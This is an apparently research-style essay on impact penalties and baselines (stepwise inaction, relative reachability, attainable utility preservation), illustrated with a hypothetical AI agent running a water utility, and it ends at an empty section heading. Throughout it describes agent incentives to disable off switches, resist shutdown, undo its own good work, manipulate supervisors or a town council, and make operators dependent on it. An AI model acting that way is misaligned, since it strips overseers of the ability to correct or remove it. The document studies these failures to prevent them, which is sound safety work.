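For a water utility, offsetting would mean undoing the agent's good work. Suppose its task is to clean up a contaminated well that would have stayed contaminated without it. If the penalty measures any difference from the baseline, the agent is penalized for as long as the well stays clean, so once it has collected its reward, it scores better by letting the contamination return. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that reversing changes made long ago may cause severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on them. For example, families might have moved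 to the district because of the clean well.

A penalty on erosion mostly avoids this problem because it measures value to people and counts only losses. A clean well can only raise the fallback level, so the agent gains nothing by spoiling it. Policy D, which taught the operators better methods, would incur no penalty for its erosion of −20. If the designer used the absolute size of the difference instead, D would incur a penalty for 20 points of deviation, and the agent would have a reason to make the operators forget what they had learned.

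Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, suggests a remedy that doesn't require a measure of human value, which is to reward the agent in every state where the task remains done, for example at every step with an intact vase. Offsetting would then reduce its reward. Lindner and colleagues object that the agent would keep receiving reward after finishing the task and so would have a new reason to prevent its shutdown. That is a serious drawback if the aim is to keep the agent easy to remove.

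### Doing nothing for one step

Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had acted the same way up to that point and then done nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized for an action once, when it takes it, and can't cancel the penalty by undoing the action. Every deviation measure passed the vase test with this baseline.

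In its simplest form, this comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it breaks, both worlds in the current comparison contain a broken vase. The usual solution is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what would happen if the agent did nothing from some point on. The calculation has five steps:

1. Start from the state just before the action.
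2. Simulate one world in which the agent takes the action, and another in which it takes the no-op.
3. In both worlds, let the agent take the no-op at every later step.
4. Score each world as it unfolds.
5. Charge the agent for the difference between the scores.

Turner and colleagues compare the two worlds at a single later moment, which is simple to compute but misses anything that happens afterward. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later moment, weighting the states k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ.

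Because a no-op counts as being switched off for one step, a rollout that consists entirely of no-ops is a forecast of what happens if the agent is shut down now, which is also what the fallback level describes. These papers score the forecasts by which states the agent could reach in them or how well it could pursue other goals. If a designer scored them by the value people can expect, each forecast would yield a fallback level:

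charge for an action = max(0, V_off after doing nothing − V_off after the action)

None of these papers proposes this formula, but its ingredients come from them.

Under policies A and E in the water example, the operators stay trained, so another day of service leaves the fallback level at 100 and the agent receives no penalty. Under B, the level falls from 100 to 70 over two years, so the agent receives an average penalty of about 0.04 per day of service. Under C, the agent receives a penalty of 60 on the day it destroys the manuals.

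Unlike a penalty on removal cost, the stepwise charge distinguishes B from E, because the agent is off in both forecasts and so the value of its future service doesn't affect the charge. The agent can become far better at its job without increasing the charge, as long as people remain equally able to manage without it. If a day without the agent would leave the fallback level unchanged, the daily charges under B add up to 30 over the two years, equal to the erosion.

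Simulating a shutdown works only if the simulated people respond as they would to a real one. Operators who believe the agent is still running won't take over, so a simulation in which it silently stops working would underestimate the fallback level. The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Nine steps were enough in Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, but a utility that stops taking apprentices may not notice the loss for eight years.

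Lindner and colleagues criticize inaction rollouts because they leave out what the agent would do next. For example, an agent that jumps can't plan its landing in the simulation, so the penalty treats the jump as a fall. They suggest using other rollout policies, such as the agent's current one. But people might shut an agent down between the jump and the landing, so a forecast of the fallback level should include that possibility. Suppose the agent has to replace a water utility's main pump. If it removes the old pump first, a shutdown that evening would leave the town without water, so the penalty would be large. The penalty would be small if the agent could install the new pump beside the old one first. When a job can't be done in a safe order, the penalty would discourage the work even if the agent were certain to finish it.

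### Damage the agent has no reason to repair

Because the agent is penalized only once, it may have no reason to repair the damage. Krakovna and colleagues show this with an agent that has to open the front door to go to a store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The inaction rollout predicts the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized for it then. After that, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the agent's penalty. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* describes a more alarming version, in which a system has built a nuclear power plant that will soon start operating, but the system has not yet added its safety features. A stepwise penalty gives the system no reason to add them.

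An agent that takes over a water plant could be in the same position. To install its own controls, it may have to disconnect the manual panels, which lowers the fallback level by 30. It is penalized for this immediately. It could later fit a switch that lets the operators use the panels again, but it would gain nothing under the formula above, because the penalty can't fall below zero. The designer could allow negative penalties, so that the agent got the 30 back for the repair. Without discounting, the agent would then gain nothing overall from a cycle of damage and repair.

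Krakovna and colleagues recommend a different solution, running the do-nothing policy from the beginning instead of from the previous step. For erosion, this means comparing people's prospects from today onward in the never-deployed world with their prospects if they shut the agent down today. The agent is then penalized for as long as the damage lasts. The table shows the agent's penalties under three baselines, assuming the designer assesses them monthly, counts only losses to people, and sets λ to 1. The fallback level is 100 before each of the first two events.

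| Event at the water utility | Starting state | Never-deployed world | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some operators retire, as they would have without the agent; fallback level falls to 90 | 10 a month | 0 | 0 |
| The agent destroys the manuals; fallback level falls to 40 | 60 a month | 60 a month | 60 once |
| The agent replaces the manuals it destroyed | Payments stop | Payments stop | No effect |

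A one-time penalty may not be enough of a deterrent. If an agent gains 2 a month in task reward by being hard to replace, it makes up for a single penalty of 60 after thirty months, but it would never make up for a penalty of 60 every month.

However, the never-deployed world is much harder to estimate. Naiff and Goel point out that it requires reasoning about a past that didn't happen, whereas the stepwise comparison needs only forecasts from the present. After two years, someone would have to guess whom the utility would have hired and what equipment it would have bought. The two stepwise forecasts share everything up to the last action, and many of their errors therefore cancel.

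As a compromise for tasks with occasional rewards, Vika proposes restarting the do-nothing simulation whenever the agent earns a reward. This would suit an agent sent to rescue a vase. But an agent that runs a water plant might earn a reward every day, and the simulation would then restart so often that the method would hardly differ from stepwise inaction.

### When switching off already means a crash

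Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper describes another problem with the stepwise baseline. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any point leads to a crash. The penalty compares the agent's action with that outcome, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would also spill in the crash.

Something similar could happen at a water utility. Suppose the agent adjusts the pressure second by second, and stopping it abruptly would burst the main and leave the town without water for ten months. The fallback level is then 0, however many operators the utility employs. If the agent now destroys the manuals and the remaining operators leave, the level is still 0, so the agent is not penalized. Switching to the never-deployed baseline would show a loss of 100, but it would show the same loss with or without the operators. Losing the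 manuals and operators would matter in a shutdown that left the main intact, because people would then need them.

Researchers disagree about whether the baseline should be safe. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy, and they consider designing such baselines for continuous control an open problem. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say it should represent what happens by default, even if the result is bad, so that the agent isn't held responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. For removal cost, people need to know that an abrupt shutdown would burst the main, but they also need a second estimate of how well they would manage if it didn't burst.

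One way to get this is to simulate a short, controlled stop. A simple controller separate from the agent could lower the pressure over an hour and then leave the plant to the operators. The fallback level would again be about 70 under B and 40 under C. The stop has to be long enough to protect the main but too short for the utility to recruit new staff, because new staff would hide the erosion under B. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better default for the car, but note that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe policy, though doing so can take a lot of time and isn't always feasible.

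### Dependence that people choose

People can also become dependent on an agent through their own decisions. Suppose a town council closes the school that trains water operators. If it would have closed the school anyway to save money, the agent isn't penalized under either the never-deployed baseline or the stepwise one. If the council closes it because the agent works so well, the baselines differ. The school would still be open in the never-deployed world, so that baseline penalizes the agent for the resulting erosion even though it has only done its job. The stepwise baseline penalizes it only for actions forecast to affect the decision, such as one more month of good service that would persuade the council. Once the decision is final, the school is closed in both forecasts, so the closure adds no further penalty.

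The penalty is meant to keep the agent removable, and people lose the same amount in a shutdown whether the agent pushed them into dependence or they chose it. That is a reason to penalize the agent even for an elected council's free choice, though doing so may seem unfair. A stronger objection is that an agent penalized for people's choices has a reason to influence those choices. It might exaggerate its own unreliability so that the council keeps the school open.

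A comment on *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* warns that exempting people's reactions from the penalty gives the agent an incentive to produce its effects through humans. For example, an agent with the goal of closing a school could recommend that people close it and incur no penalty.

*Test cases for impact regularisation methods* includes an example of each danger. In one, a system could persuade people to release destructive nanobots that it would be penalized for releasing itself. In the other, a system expects its supervisor to assign a task with a large impact, and could manipulate the supervisor into choosing a smaller one. The author believed that every published method avoided the first kind of manipulation but, in its default form, did not prevent the second.

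A stepwise rollout that models people's reactions would at least penalize the agent for recommending that the school close, because the school closes in one forecast and stays open in the other. But the agent would still have a motive to exaggerate its faults. If it expected to be penalized next month for its good service, it could reduce that penalty by making people trust it less now.

### What replaces a removed agent

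So far, the fallback has been human operators, but the utility might switch on another AI instead. Armstrong and Levinstein raise a version of this problem in a footnote, where they note that people would probably try turning the AI on again if the start signal failed. They suggest that the AI could be made to disregard such attempts, but leave the details to other work.

A forecast of the fallback level has to exclude restarts too. If it included people switching the same agent back on the next morning, the fallback level would almost equal the value with the agent running, and the removal cost would appear close to zero however dependent people had become.

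It is harder to decide whether the fallback should include a replacement agent. If the utility could install a competitor's agent within a month of the shutdown under policy B, service would be worth 5 in the first month and 13 in each of the other nine. The fallback level would then be 122 instead of 70, and the removal cost would fall from 60 to 8. The fallback level of 122 is right if the fault is specific to the first agent. If both agents run on the same underlying model and the fault is in that model, people would have to remove both, so the right level is 70.

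The never-deployed level also depends on what the utility would have used instead. If it would have used only human operators, the level is 100, and with the competitor's agent available as a replacement, erosion is −22. If it would have bought the competitor's agent at the outset, the level is 130 and erosion, with the same replacement available, is 8.

Replacements can also hide a loss that several agents cause together. Suppose two agents share the work at the plant and either could immediately take over from the other. Removing one does people almost no harm, so neither is penalized when the operators leave. If people then have to remove both, the town is as badly off as under B. To detect this, the designer has to calculate the fallback level as if people had switched off every agent they might need to remove at the same time. Those might be all copies of one model, all products from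 one developer, or every AI agent at the utility.

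## Relative reachability and the future-task penalty

After choosing a baseline, a designer still has to express the difference between two worlds as a number. Measuring the difference in value to people would require somebody to specify what people value. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead counting the states an agent can still reach. If an agent can still bring about everything it could have otherwise, it has presumably done no lasting damage, whatever people turn out to want.

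### Counting reachable states

The *reachability* of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor, and the maximum is over all policies open to the agent. With γ at 0.9, the state the agent is already in has a reachability of 1, a state three steps away has about 0.73, and a state it can never reach has 0. With γ at 1, the time taken doesn't matter, and R is the agent's best chance of ever getting to y.

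The simplest deviation measure, *unreachability*, considers only how hard it is to get from the current state s to the baseline state s′:

unreachability = 1 − R(s; s′)

*Relative reachability* considers every state y, and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

relative reachability = (1/|S|) × the sum over all y of max(0, R(s′; y) − R(s; y))

Here |S| is the number of states. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the formula with two vases that the agent can break but not mend, so |S| = 4. The table uses their example, with γ = 1 and both vases intact in the baseline.

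| Current state | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | All four | 0 | 0 |
| First vase broken | First broken; both broken | 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Both broken | Both broken | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Unreachability rises to its maximum of 1 as soon as one vase breaks, because the agent can no longer return to the baseline. It would still be 1 if the agent broke a hundred vases, so an agent that has to break one has no reason to spare the rest.

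The relative reachability penalty keeps rising, but not by much. In a room with any number of vases, the penalty is 1 − 1/2ᵏ after k of them have broken. The first broken vase accounts for half of the largest possible penalty, and the next ninety-nine together account for almost all of the other half. The eleventh adds less than 0.001. An agent whose task requires several irreversible changes would therefore be penalized very little for further ones.

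The Box test checks whether a measure can tell a small irreversible change from a large one. A box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, and the agent can still move it afterward. Either way, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can never restore the exact starting position. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per move.

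When Krakovna and colleagues used unreachability as the deviation measure, the agent pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines they tried, just as it did with no penalty. Both paths incurred the maximum penalty, so it took the shorter one. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it took the longer path under every baseline, because pushing the box into the corner makes many more states unreachable.

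### What people could reach without the agent

The formula takes the maximum over the agent's policies, so relative reachability depends on what the agent could still do. Naiff and Goel call such measures *indexical* and warn that a powerful enough agent can change the world drastically while keeping its own options open. To estimate the fallback level, a designer would have to count what people could still reach with the agent off. In the two-vase example, this count matches the agent's own, provided people can't mend vases either, but the two differ greatly when the agent has abilities that people lack.

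Suppose a water plant has one valve, open or closed, and one manual panel, locked or unlocked. The agent can move the valve and has the password to the panel. The operators can move the valve only from an unlocked panel, and they can't lock or unlock it. The valve is open and the panel unlocked when the agent locks the panel. With γ at 1:

| Who acts | Reachable if the panel stays unlocked | Reachable once it is locked | Relative reachability |
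|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | All four states | All four states | 0 |
| The operators, with the agent off | Valve open or closed, panel unlocked | Valve open, panel locked | 2/4 = 0.5 |

The agent has lost nothing, because it can unlock the panel whenever it likes, but the operators have lost all control of the valve. With γ at 0.9, the agent's figure rises to only about 0.05, for the extra step of unlocking, while the operators' figure is 0.48. A penalty on the agent's own loss of options would barely discourage it from shutting the operators out.

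Putting people into the formula creates a new problem, because the formula assumes that whoever acts will follow the best possible policy. If an agent destroyed the plant's manuals, a perfect operator would still find the right sequence of switches, so the measured loss would be zero. The calculation therefore needs a forecast of what the actual operators would do, given what they know.

Heitzig and Potham use such a forecast. They object that reachability and attainable utility both measure, from the agent's perspective, what its actions foreclose. They replace the best policy with a model of how people with a given goal behave, including their habits and limited rationality. They then calculate the discounted probability that a person attains the goal, which they call a hybrid of the two older measures. But they calculate it with the agent running, so it is closer to V_on. To get the fallback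 level, one could substitute an agent that only takes no-ops.

This substitution matters in a scenario from Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. They train a helper to maximize the number or variety of states that another agent, the leader, can reach within a few steps. In one of their grid worlds, a door separates the leader from its goal and stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper's score is high while it stands there, even though the door would close if somebody removed the helper. A helper that wedged the door open permanently would make the leader much less dependent on it but would score no higher.

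### The off-switch test

Relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility preservation, in its usual form, counts both losses and gains. Krakovna and colleagues tried both options with each measure in a small world that Turner and colleagues had designed. In that world, a shutdown ends the episode before the agent can reach its goal, unless the agent disables its off switch.

With the do-nothing baseline, the agent disabled the switch under both relative reachability and attainable utility when the penalty counted only losses. When the penalty counted all differences, it left the switch alone.

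Relative reachability doesn't penalize the agent for disabling its off switch because it penalizes only lost options. In this world, the baseline of doing nothing leads to shutdown, and an agent that is off can't reach anything. Disabling the switch therefore leaves the agent with more options than the baseline does. A penalty on all differences from the baseline would penalize that gain. Turner and colleagues give the same explanation for penalizing increases as well as decreases, and relative reachability also failed their version of the test.

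Krakovna and colleagues add several caveats:

- They have no results for the stepwise baseline, because their method of simulating inaction assumes a deterministic world and this one isn't.
- With the starting state as the baseline, no version of the penalty led the agent to disable the switch, which they put down to the act being irreversible.
- The split between the two kinds of penalty did not appear in another test world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck in place and the episode continues. The result therefore depends on how the designer represents being switched off.
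- Penalizing all differences can also hold the agent back from making changes that people want.

Under either option, a penalty on erosion would not protect the off switch. The fallback level is calculated on the assumption that shutdown succeeds, so it doesn't change when the agent makes shutdown impossible. Carey and Everitt's separate obedience condition has to protect the switch instead. If it does, the designer is free to count only people's losses.

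### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derive a similar measure from the reason side effects matter in the first place, which is that people may want something else done in the same place afterward. A broken vase is a loss because somebody may later want to put flowers in it. The agent therefore receives a bonus for leaving the world in a state where it could complete other tasks. The calculation has four steps:

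1. At each step, suppose that the current task ends with probability 1 − γ and a new one begins in whatever state the agent has left behind.
2. Draw the new task at random. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely.
3. Work out the number of steps N that the best policy would need, and score the task at γᴺ.
4. Average the scores over all tasks, multiply by a weight β, and add the result to the agent's reward.

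Like relative reachability with the starting-state baseline, this version gives the agent a reason to take the sushi away from the person. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this with an imaginary reference agent that has followed the do-nothing policy from the start. Both agents attempt the later task, and the real one scores only once both have finished:

score for a task = E[γ^max(N, N′)]

N is the number of steps the real agent needs to finish the task from the state it has left behind, and N′ is the number the reference agent needs from its own state. Suppose the reference agent needs three steps and γ is 0.9. The real agent then scores 0.73 if it needs three steps or fewer, and 0.59 if it needs five. If the reference agent can never finish because somebody has eaten the sushi, the real agent scores zero whatever it does, so it gains nothing by taking the dish away.

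In a deterministic world, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the do-nothing baseline. The agent's shortfall on each task is γ^N′ − γ^max(N, N′), which equals max(0, γ^N′ − γ^N), the quantity that relative reachability averages. The agent has no reason to interfere. Since max(N, N′) is at least N′, no policy can score above γ^N′ on any task, and doing nothing already achieves that score.

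The proof doesn't extend to worlds with chance events. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who has a 10% chance of walking into a room and knocking over a vase. The agent should let the person knock it over in those cases, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. A comparison with the average outcome can't capture both requirements. They suggest comparing the agent with what would have happened given the same chance events, but it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. A water utility would have the same difficulty with a drought or a wave of resignations that might have occurred without the agent.

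The experiments again used small grid worlds. Besides the Box test, they included two puzzles in which boxes block coins the agent has to collect. The agent can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places where they get stuck. The researchers compared the bonus with a simpler reward for being able to return to the starting state. They also tried a neural network that estimates the bonus without computing it exactly. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

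| Agent's extra reward | Box | Two boxes and two coins | Three boxes and three coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, estimated | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

In the coin puzzles, the reward for returning to the starting state had no effect because the coins vanish when the agent collects them, so the agent can't return to that state whatever happens to the boxes. The future-task bonus prevented every side effect where the researchers could compute it exactly. In the Sushi world, the exact version interfered in every episode without the reference agent and in none with it. In the largest puzzle, which is still tiny, the estimated version failed to prevent about a third of the side effects.

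### Later tasks for people to do alone

With a few changes, the future-task bonus can measure how well people could cope after a shutdown. The probability 1 − γ becomes the chance that people shut the agent down at a given step. N becomes the time people would then need to do the task by themselves, and N′ the time they would have needed if the agent had never arrived. Krakovna and colleagues don't propose this version, but their argument against interference still applies in a deterministic world, because reducing N below N′ still can't raise the score above γ^N′.

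Suppose a utility lists three tasks that its operators might have to do after a shutdown, and γ is 0.9 per day.

| Task | Days needed if never deployed | Days needed after a shutdown now | Best possible score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a burst main | 2 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Flush a contaminated tank | 4 | 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Recalibrate the sensors | 5 | 3 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The agent loses 0.28 on the burst main. It gains nothing for making the operators faster with the sensors, so this improvement can't offset the loss. If a designer instead adds everything up into one fallback level, a gain in one skill can cancel a loss in another.

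*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) is the closest published work to this idea. Earlier work on side effects considers only the agent's own future abilities, but this paper lets the later tasks belong to others, who may have different abilities. In its basic model, the agent finishes and leaves before anyone else acts. The agent's final reward includes the reward the others can then expect, multiplied by a weight α. One variant counts only losses relative to the starting state. Because the agent has already left, the others' expected reward is a kind of fallback level.

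In one of their experiments, two agents in a grid world each have to build a box in a workshop that has only one key. In the version where they work at the same time, the first agent scores −24 if it walks off with the key, and the second, unable to finish, scores −123. If the first agent returns the key, it scores −25 and the second scores −33. Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and gains the second 90, so the first agent returns it as soon as α exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. This suggests that even a very small penalty weight can be enough when an agent could easily leave people able to cope. The result is little evidence about jobs that the agent can't do in a safe order, such as some pump replacements.

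Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can give the agent a reason never to finish, since it may be penalized on finishing for the state in which it leaves others. This would be a bad incentive for an agent that people may want to shut down. They prove that the problem disappears if every step carries a negative reward and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The future-task bonus handles the problem differently. The agent receives a fraction 1 − γ of the bonus at every step and the full bonus at the end. If it stays in a state forever, the discounted fractions add up to the full bonus, which is what it would receive by stopping there.

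### Which states should count

Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so locking the operators out of the plant's only valve scored 0.5 in the example above, the same as breaking one vase. In a real plant, it would also give equal weight to a huge number of states that differ only in details nobody cares about.

In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state its own weight, which designers might learn from human feedback. Krakovna went further in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that an impact measure probably can't be useful without some information about human preferences. Krakovna also proposed describing the world as coarsely as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. The description might distinguish green vases from red ones but ignore the positions of their molecules.

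In the valve example, removal cost depends on how the designer describes the states. Suppose the agent does whatever people ask while it is running, so they can reach all four states with its help. Without it, they can reach two states if the panel is unlocked and one if it is locked. Removal cost, measured as the share of states that people would lose in a shutdown, is then 0.5 with the panel unlocked and 0.75 with it locked. But people can already do everything they need to with the panel unlocked, and the 0.5 comes entirely from states in which it is locked, which they have no reason to want. If the designer counts only whether people can open and close the valve, removal cost is 0 with the panel unlocked and 0.5 with it locked.

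Discounting also introduces weights, even if the designer doesn't want them. Naiff and Goel note that in the future-task measure, losing a state counts for less if it was already hard to reach in the baseline. With γ at 0.9 per day, a job that would have taken the operators thirty days can contribute at most about 0.04 to the penalty. Rebuilding a flooded pumping station might take that long, and losing the ability to do it could be far worse for the town than losing the ability to do a job that takes an afternoon. A designer could correct for this with a larger weight or a γ closer to 1.

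Reachability also leaves out what operators must give up to complete a task. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a state can be one step away and still require a large loss to reach. If operators could restore the water within a day only by spending the whole year's budget, they would still score as almost fully capable on this measure.

All this weakens the hope of protecting people's options without knowing what they value. But a utility can list the jobs its operators must be able to do without a complete theory of value, and a weighted list of those jobs is much easier to write than the utility function in Carey and Everitt's condition. However, any ability the utility leaves off the list gets no protection.

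### Beyond small grids

The exact form of relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states. A plant with only twenty valves, each open or closed, has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that they couldn't compute it for anything more complex than a grid world, and they relied on a perfect simulator for the baseline. They suggested using a set of representative states and giving partial credit when the agent can get close to a state it can't reach exactly. The neural network in the 2020 paper was a step in this direction. It made the three-box puzzle feasible, but the agent still caused about one side effect per episode.

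A version of the penalty that measures what people can do would need fewer target states if it used a short list of tasks. But each task requires a forecast of whether the operators could do it without the agent, and people's skills are much harder to simulate than boxes on a grid.

According to Krakovna on AXRP, the most complex setting used to test an impact measure by 2021 was SafeLife, a game also played on a grid, where the measure tested was attainable utility preservation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* has since applied a similar penalty to language-model agents, but it compares overseers' scores for each action with their scores for a cautious default instead of counting reachable states.

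## Attainable utility preservation

A list of jobs protects only the abilities someone thought to include. *Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, might avoid this weakness because its designer can use random goals. Carey and Everitt also propose AUP as one of two impact measures that could substitute for caution, their condition that people's expected utility after a shutdown never fall below a neutral level.

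### Why caution needs a substitute

Caution refers to the human's true utility function, and designers who had that function could have the agent maximize it. Carey and Everitt also argue that a corrigible agent should accept correction even when its designers have got its utility function wrong, so a method that takes the right function as an input assumes the problem is already solved. Nayebi similarly objects that relying on an explicit human utility function limits practical use.

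These objections are weaker against a rough measure of utility. Suppose the water utility measures only the value of its water service. That is enough to exclude policies B and C, under which service would suffer after a shutdown. The same measure would be dangerous to maximize, since an agent could raise it by draining the river or exhausting the staff. When the measure is used as a constraint, the agent has no reason to push it past the threshold. But an agent that gains from being hard to replace could still look for easy ways to reach the threshold, for example by keeping manuals that count toward the measure but that no operator can follow.

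A substitute for the true utility function has to be good, though it need not be complete. AUP is meant to work without any measure of human utility.

### How the penalty works

Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a repeated exchange in which designers write a reward, the agent follows it, and the designers correct it when they see a mistake. They can easily redirect a factory robot that has gone to the wrong place, but a correction comes too late if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. The agent should therefore stay able to do well on the corrected reward, which nobody knows yet. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) makes the agent preserve its ability to pursue a set of other, *auxiliary* goals, on the theory that most abilities increase or decrease together. For example, a robot that breaks its own arm gets worse at nearly everything.

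For each auxiliary goal i, the attainable utility Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal alone. With ∅ for the no-op, the formulas are:

penalty(s, a) = the sum over all i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = the sum over all i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The absolute value makes gains and losses count equally. Dividing by the scale expresses the penalty as a fraction of everything the agent could otherwise achieve, so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. A designer can instead divide by the penalty for some mild action. An earlier version in *Towards a New Impact Measure* used making a single paperclip. Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ loosely as how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong.

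Suppose a water utility's agent has to clean a reservoir. Draining it first is quicker and earns a task reward of 1, while cleaning it in sections earns 0.8. The designer has chosen three auxiliary goals. The numbers are again invented.

| Action | Keep pressure up | Keep reservoir full | Flush the pipes | Total change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
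| Drain the reservoir | 7 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 0.40 |
| Clean in sections | 9.5 | 7.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.05 |

With λ at 0.67, draining scores 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 and cleaning in sections scores 0.8 − 0.03 = 0.77, so the agent chooses the slower method. Any λ above about 0.57 leads to the same choice. The reward has no term for pressure or the reservoir's level, and neither auxiliary goal has to be something the utility wants.

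### Tests in grid worlds

In 2019 Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. In each, the agent earned 1 for completing its task. If it caused a particular side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 from its performance score without showing the agent the deduction. Three worlds tested whether the agent would push a crate irretrievably into a corner, bump into a pacing person, or disable its off switch. The other two were the offsetting test with the vase on a conveyor belt and the interference test with the pallet on its way to a person. The auxiliary goals were 30 random functions that gave every state a number between 0 and 1.

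The main version of AUP planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The researchers compared it with relative reachability, an agent with no penalty, and variants of AUP that each changed one design choice.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, learned without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
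| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, do-nothing baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

As few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, which supports the theory that abilities are correlated. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains, so they credit AUP's better results to these design choices.

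The off-switch test shows why the agent has to simulate more than one step. The agent has two moves to disable the switch, and the best possible result is that it leaves the switch alone and fails its task. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996, as in the experiments. If the agent disables the switch at once, it can collect 1/(1 − γ) = 250. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next and collect 249. The penalty is therefore 1, or about 0.4% of the scale. If the simulation instead continues the no-ops until the shutdown, the comparison is between an agent that is on and one that is off, and the difference is about 250.

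The learned version could compare only single steps, so it disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. With λ that high, AUP also stopped the agent from finishing ordinary tasks. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every attainable utility to zero, so the penalty equaled its scaling term and the adjusted reward was 1 − λ, which was negative.

Nobody in these worlds depends on the agent, so shutting it down harms no one. The off-switch test therefore measures obedience and doesn't show whether an agent would make its shutdown harmful to people. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner said that AUP can help keep an off switch usable but does little about manipulation, except where manipulation is a way to gain power. He advised against calling a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible.

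### Whose abilities AUP preserves

Like relative reachability, AUP measures the agent's abilities and not people's. *Towards a New Impact Measure* mentions tracking the utilities that humanity can attain instead, but rejects this as complicated and reports that the agent's own attainable utilities work better as a proxy. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan observed that when a robot breaks a vase, the loss seems to be the owner's. Turner replied that if people can still correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing, people's prospects can fall only so far. He added that the robot's ability is an imperfect guide to people's, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

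The limit holds only while people can use the robot. Filan made this explicit later in the interview, suggesting that preserving the agent's abilities comes close to preserving people's if the agent is their main way of getting things done, and Turner agreed. But that dependence is what a penalty on removal cost should prevent, because people who do everything through an agent lose the most when they switch it off.

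The next table extends the reservoir example. The middle column gives the AUP penalty as a share of the agent's attainable utility, which totals 20. The last column gives what people would lose on the same three goals if they had to manage with the agent off. Their total before the action is 16.

| Action | Change for the agent | Loss for people without it |
|---|---|---|
| Drain the reservoir | 0.40 | 0.31 |
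| Delete the manuals but keep a private copy | 0 | 0.63 |
| Learn to run the pumps better | 0.15 | 0 |
| Train the operators | 0 | 0 |

The two measures roughly agree about the reservoir, a physical change that affects everyone, but disagree completely about the manuals, for the same reason as with the locked valve panel. Even an auxiliary goal about the manuals themselves would show no loss, since the agent can reprint them at any time. The same is true of the operators' skills if the agent could retrain them. AUP does penalize the agent for getting better at running the pumps, although that leaves people no worse off after a shutdown.

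AUP might still indirectly discourage an agent from becoming indispensable. According to *Towards a New Impact Measure*, AUP agents would take great care not to change the likelihood that people shut them down, because an agent that is off can't attain anything. Suppose an auxiliary goal is worth 100 if the water agent stays on and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can't influence the next inspection, and it expects a 20% chance of shutdown afterward, so the goal's attainable utility is 80. If the agent lets the operators leave, the water company becomes more reluctant to stop it, and the chance of shutdown falls to 5%. Attainable utility then rises to 95, and AUP penalizes the agent for the 15-point increase.

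Turner did not apply the argument to dependence, and it works poorly there. Policies B and E have the same removal cost, although the operators gradually leave only under B. Both policies would therefore make the utility equally reluctant to shut the agent down, and both would incur the same penalty. And if shutdown was already unlikely, the agent's attainable utility would hardly change, however dependent people became.

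### Scoring what people could do without the agent

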